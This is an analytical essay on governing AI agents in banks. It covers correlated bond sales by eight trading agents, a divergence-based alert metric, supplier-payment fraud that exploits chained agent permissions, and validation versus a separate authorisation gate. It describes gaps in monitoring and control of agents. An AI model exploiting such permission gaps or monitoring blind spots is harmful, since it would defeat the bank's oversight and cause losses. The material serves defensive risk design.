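Suppose eight trading agents are each allowed to sell up to $20 million of the same bond, which normally trades $200 million a day. All eight read the same news service, and when it carries a false report of a default, each sells its full $20 million. Their combined sales of $160 million push the price down by an average of 2%, so the bank receives $3.2 million less than it would have at the earlier price.

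Each agent has obeyed its mandate. A limit on the bank's total exposure might not stop them, because selling reduces the bank's holdings. The bank's trading-risk team could detect the problem if it sees all the orders together, but each agent's owner sees only that agent's $20 million in sales. A shared limit of $60 million on sales of the bond would stop the selling after three agents. Someone must be responsible for that limit and have the power to suspend other desks' agents.

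De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this "shared-environment coupling", since the agents react to the same signal without coordinating. They propose comparing what a group of agents does with what the bank expects:

M₂ = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence ÷ ln 2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two sets of proportions are. M₂ is 1 when the agents behave exactly as expected and 0 when the two sets have nothing in common. If the agents normally sell in 10% of their decisions, hold in 80% and buy in 10%, but today sell in 60%, hold in 35% and buy in 5%, M₂ falls to about 0.79. The bank could then reduce their limits.

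A true report of a default would produce the same fall, so the trading-risk team can use the measure as an alert but not to decide whether the agents are wrong. According to the paper, the approach works only if important actions all pass through a control point, the bank can measure the harm it cares about, and it can respond before serious damage occurs. Eight agents could easily sell in a few seconds, so a shared hard limit would be safer here. The paper tests its ideas in two simulations and states that these do not show that the architecture works in production.

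Permissions can also combine to allow fraud. Suppose one of the bank's agents may add any supplier who sends a completed form, another may approve invoices from listed suppliers, and a third may pay approved invoices of up to £10,000. A criminal who sends a convincing form and a £9,500 invoice could be paid, even though no single agent may both add a supplier and pay it. Banks have long split such duties between employees to prevent this, but the split gives little protection if each agent accepts the previous one's work without checking it.

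The identity team can see all three sets of permissions and could search them for dangerous chains. It may not know which chains are dangerous, so the procurement team has to explain how a supplier gets paid. The bank could then require a person to approve every new supplier. It also needs one owner for the whole process, because otherwise each owner can truthfully report that their agent did what it was allowed to do. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier research showing that checking a group decision process for such gaps in responsibility is computationally very hard in general, so a bank is unlikely to find every gap by analysis beforehand.

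### Extending model-risk management to actions

One proposed remedy is to make model-risk management responsible for a system's actions as well as its estimates. Validators would examine and approve the agent together with its tools, permissions, thresholds and gate. SR 26-2 doesn't require this, but Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC considers some model-risk principles instructive for generative and agentic AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how quickly a system changes and how much harm it could do.

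The best argument for this is that large banks already have the necessary people and habits. Their model-risk teams keep inventories, work independently of the developers and can object to a system before the bank uses it. If the validators' approval covered the 0.70 threshold, the manager could not change it without involving them. The validators would also have to look for rules that bypass the model and compare a credit model's final decisions across groups, which a separate gate team might have no reason to do.

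The main weakness of validation is speed. Suppose the bank has 20 agents, their providers update the models every month, and each retest takes 15 working days. That is 3,600 days of work a year, enough for about 16 full-time validators. The bank could automate much of the testing, but it would still be estimating how often an agent goes wrong, and no validator would be available to check a payment the agent proposed at two in the morning. If the bank instead put the validators in charge of authorisation before execution, they would be running a control that they are supposed to judge independently.

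The approach might also inherit SR 11-7's focus on single models, which the American Banker article criticised. Adding permissions to each model's file would not show the validators that eight agents might sell the same bond.

### Keeping authorisation separate

A bank can instead keep the gate as a separate control with its own owner, rules and tests. Singapore's SAFR framework is one such design. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also separate what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do.

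As with trading orders, this approach applies the same limit whichever system submits the request, so nobody has to decide first whether that system counts as a model. The bank can also apply one limit to a group of agents, which is the most direct way to prevent the combined bond sales.

But a gate can only enforce the conditions people set for it, so it would allow every decision of the discriminatory credit model and apply the wrong fraud threshold as written. A separate gate could also make the gaps worse if its owners never spoke to the validators, because each team would have more reason to assume that the other had covered the risk.

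The case for a separate gate is stronger where the harm is immediate and the bank can write an exact rule, as with payment limits, while extending model-risk management is more useful where the harm appears only across many decisions, as with unequal loan approvals. A bank can combine the two by having operations run the gate and validators test whether its thresholds and rules achieve their purpose. The validators would need the authority to have a rule changed, but not to approve individual payments.

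That arrangement does not settle who should own harm that several systems cause together. Under the three lines of defence, the natural candidate is the most junior executive responsible for all of those systems. For the supplier agents, that might be the head of procurement. For eight trading agents on different desks, it could be the head of trading, who would have to accept responsibility for a loss even if every agent had stayed within its limit.
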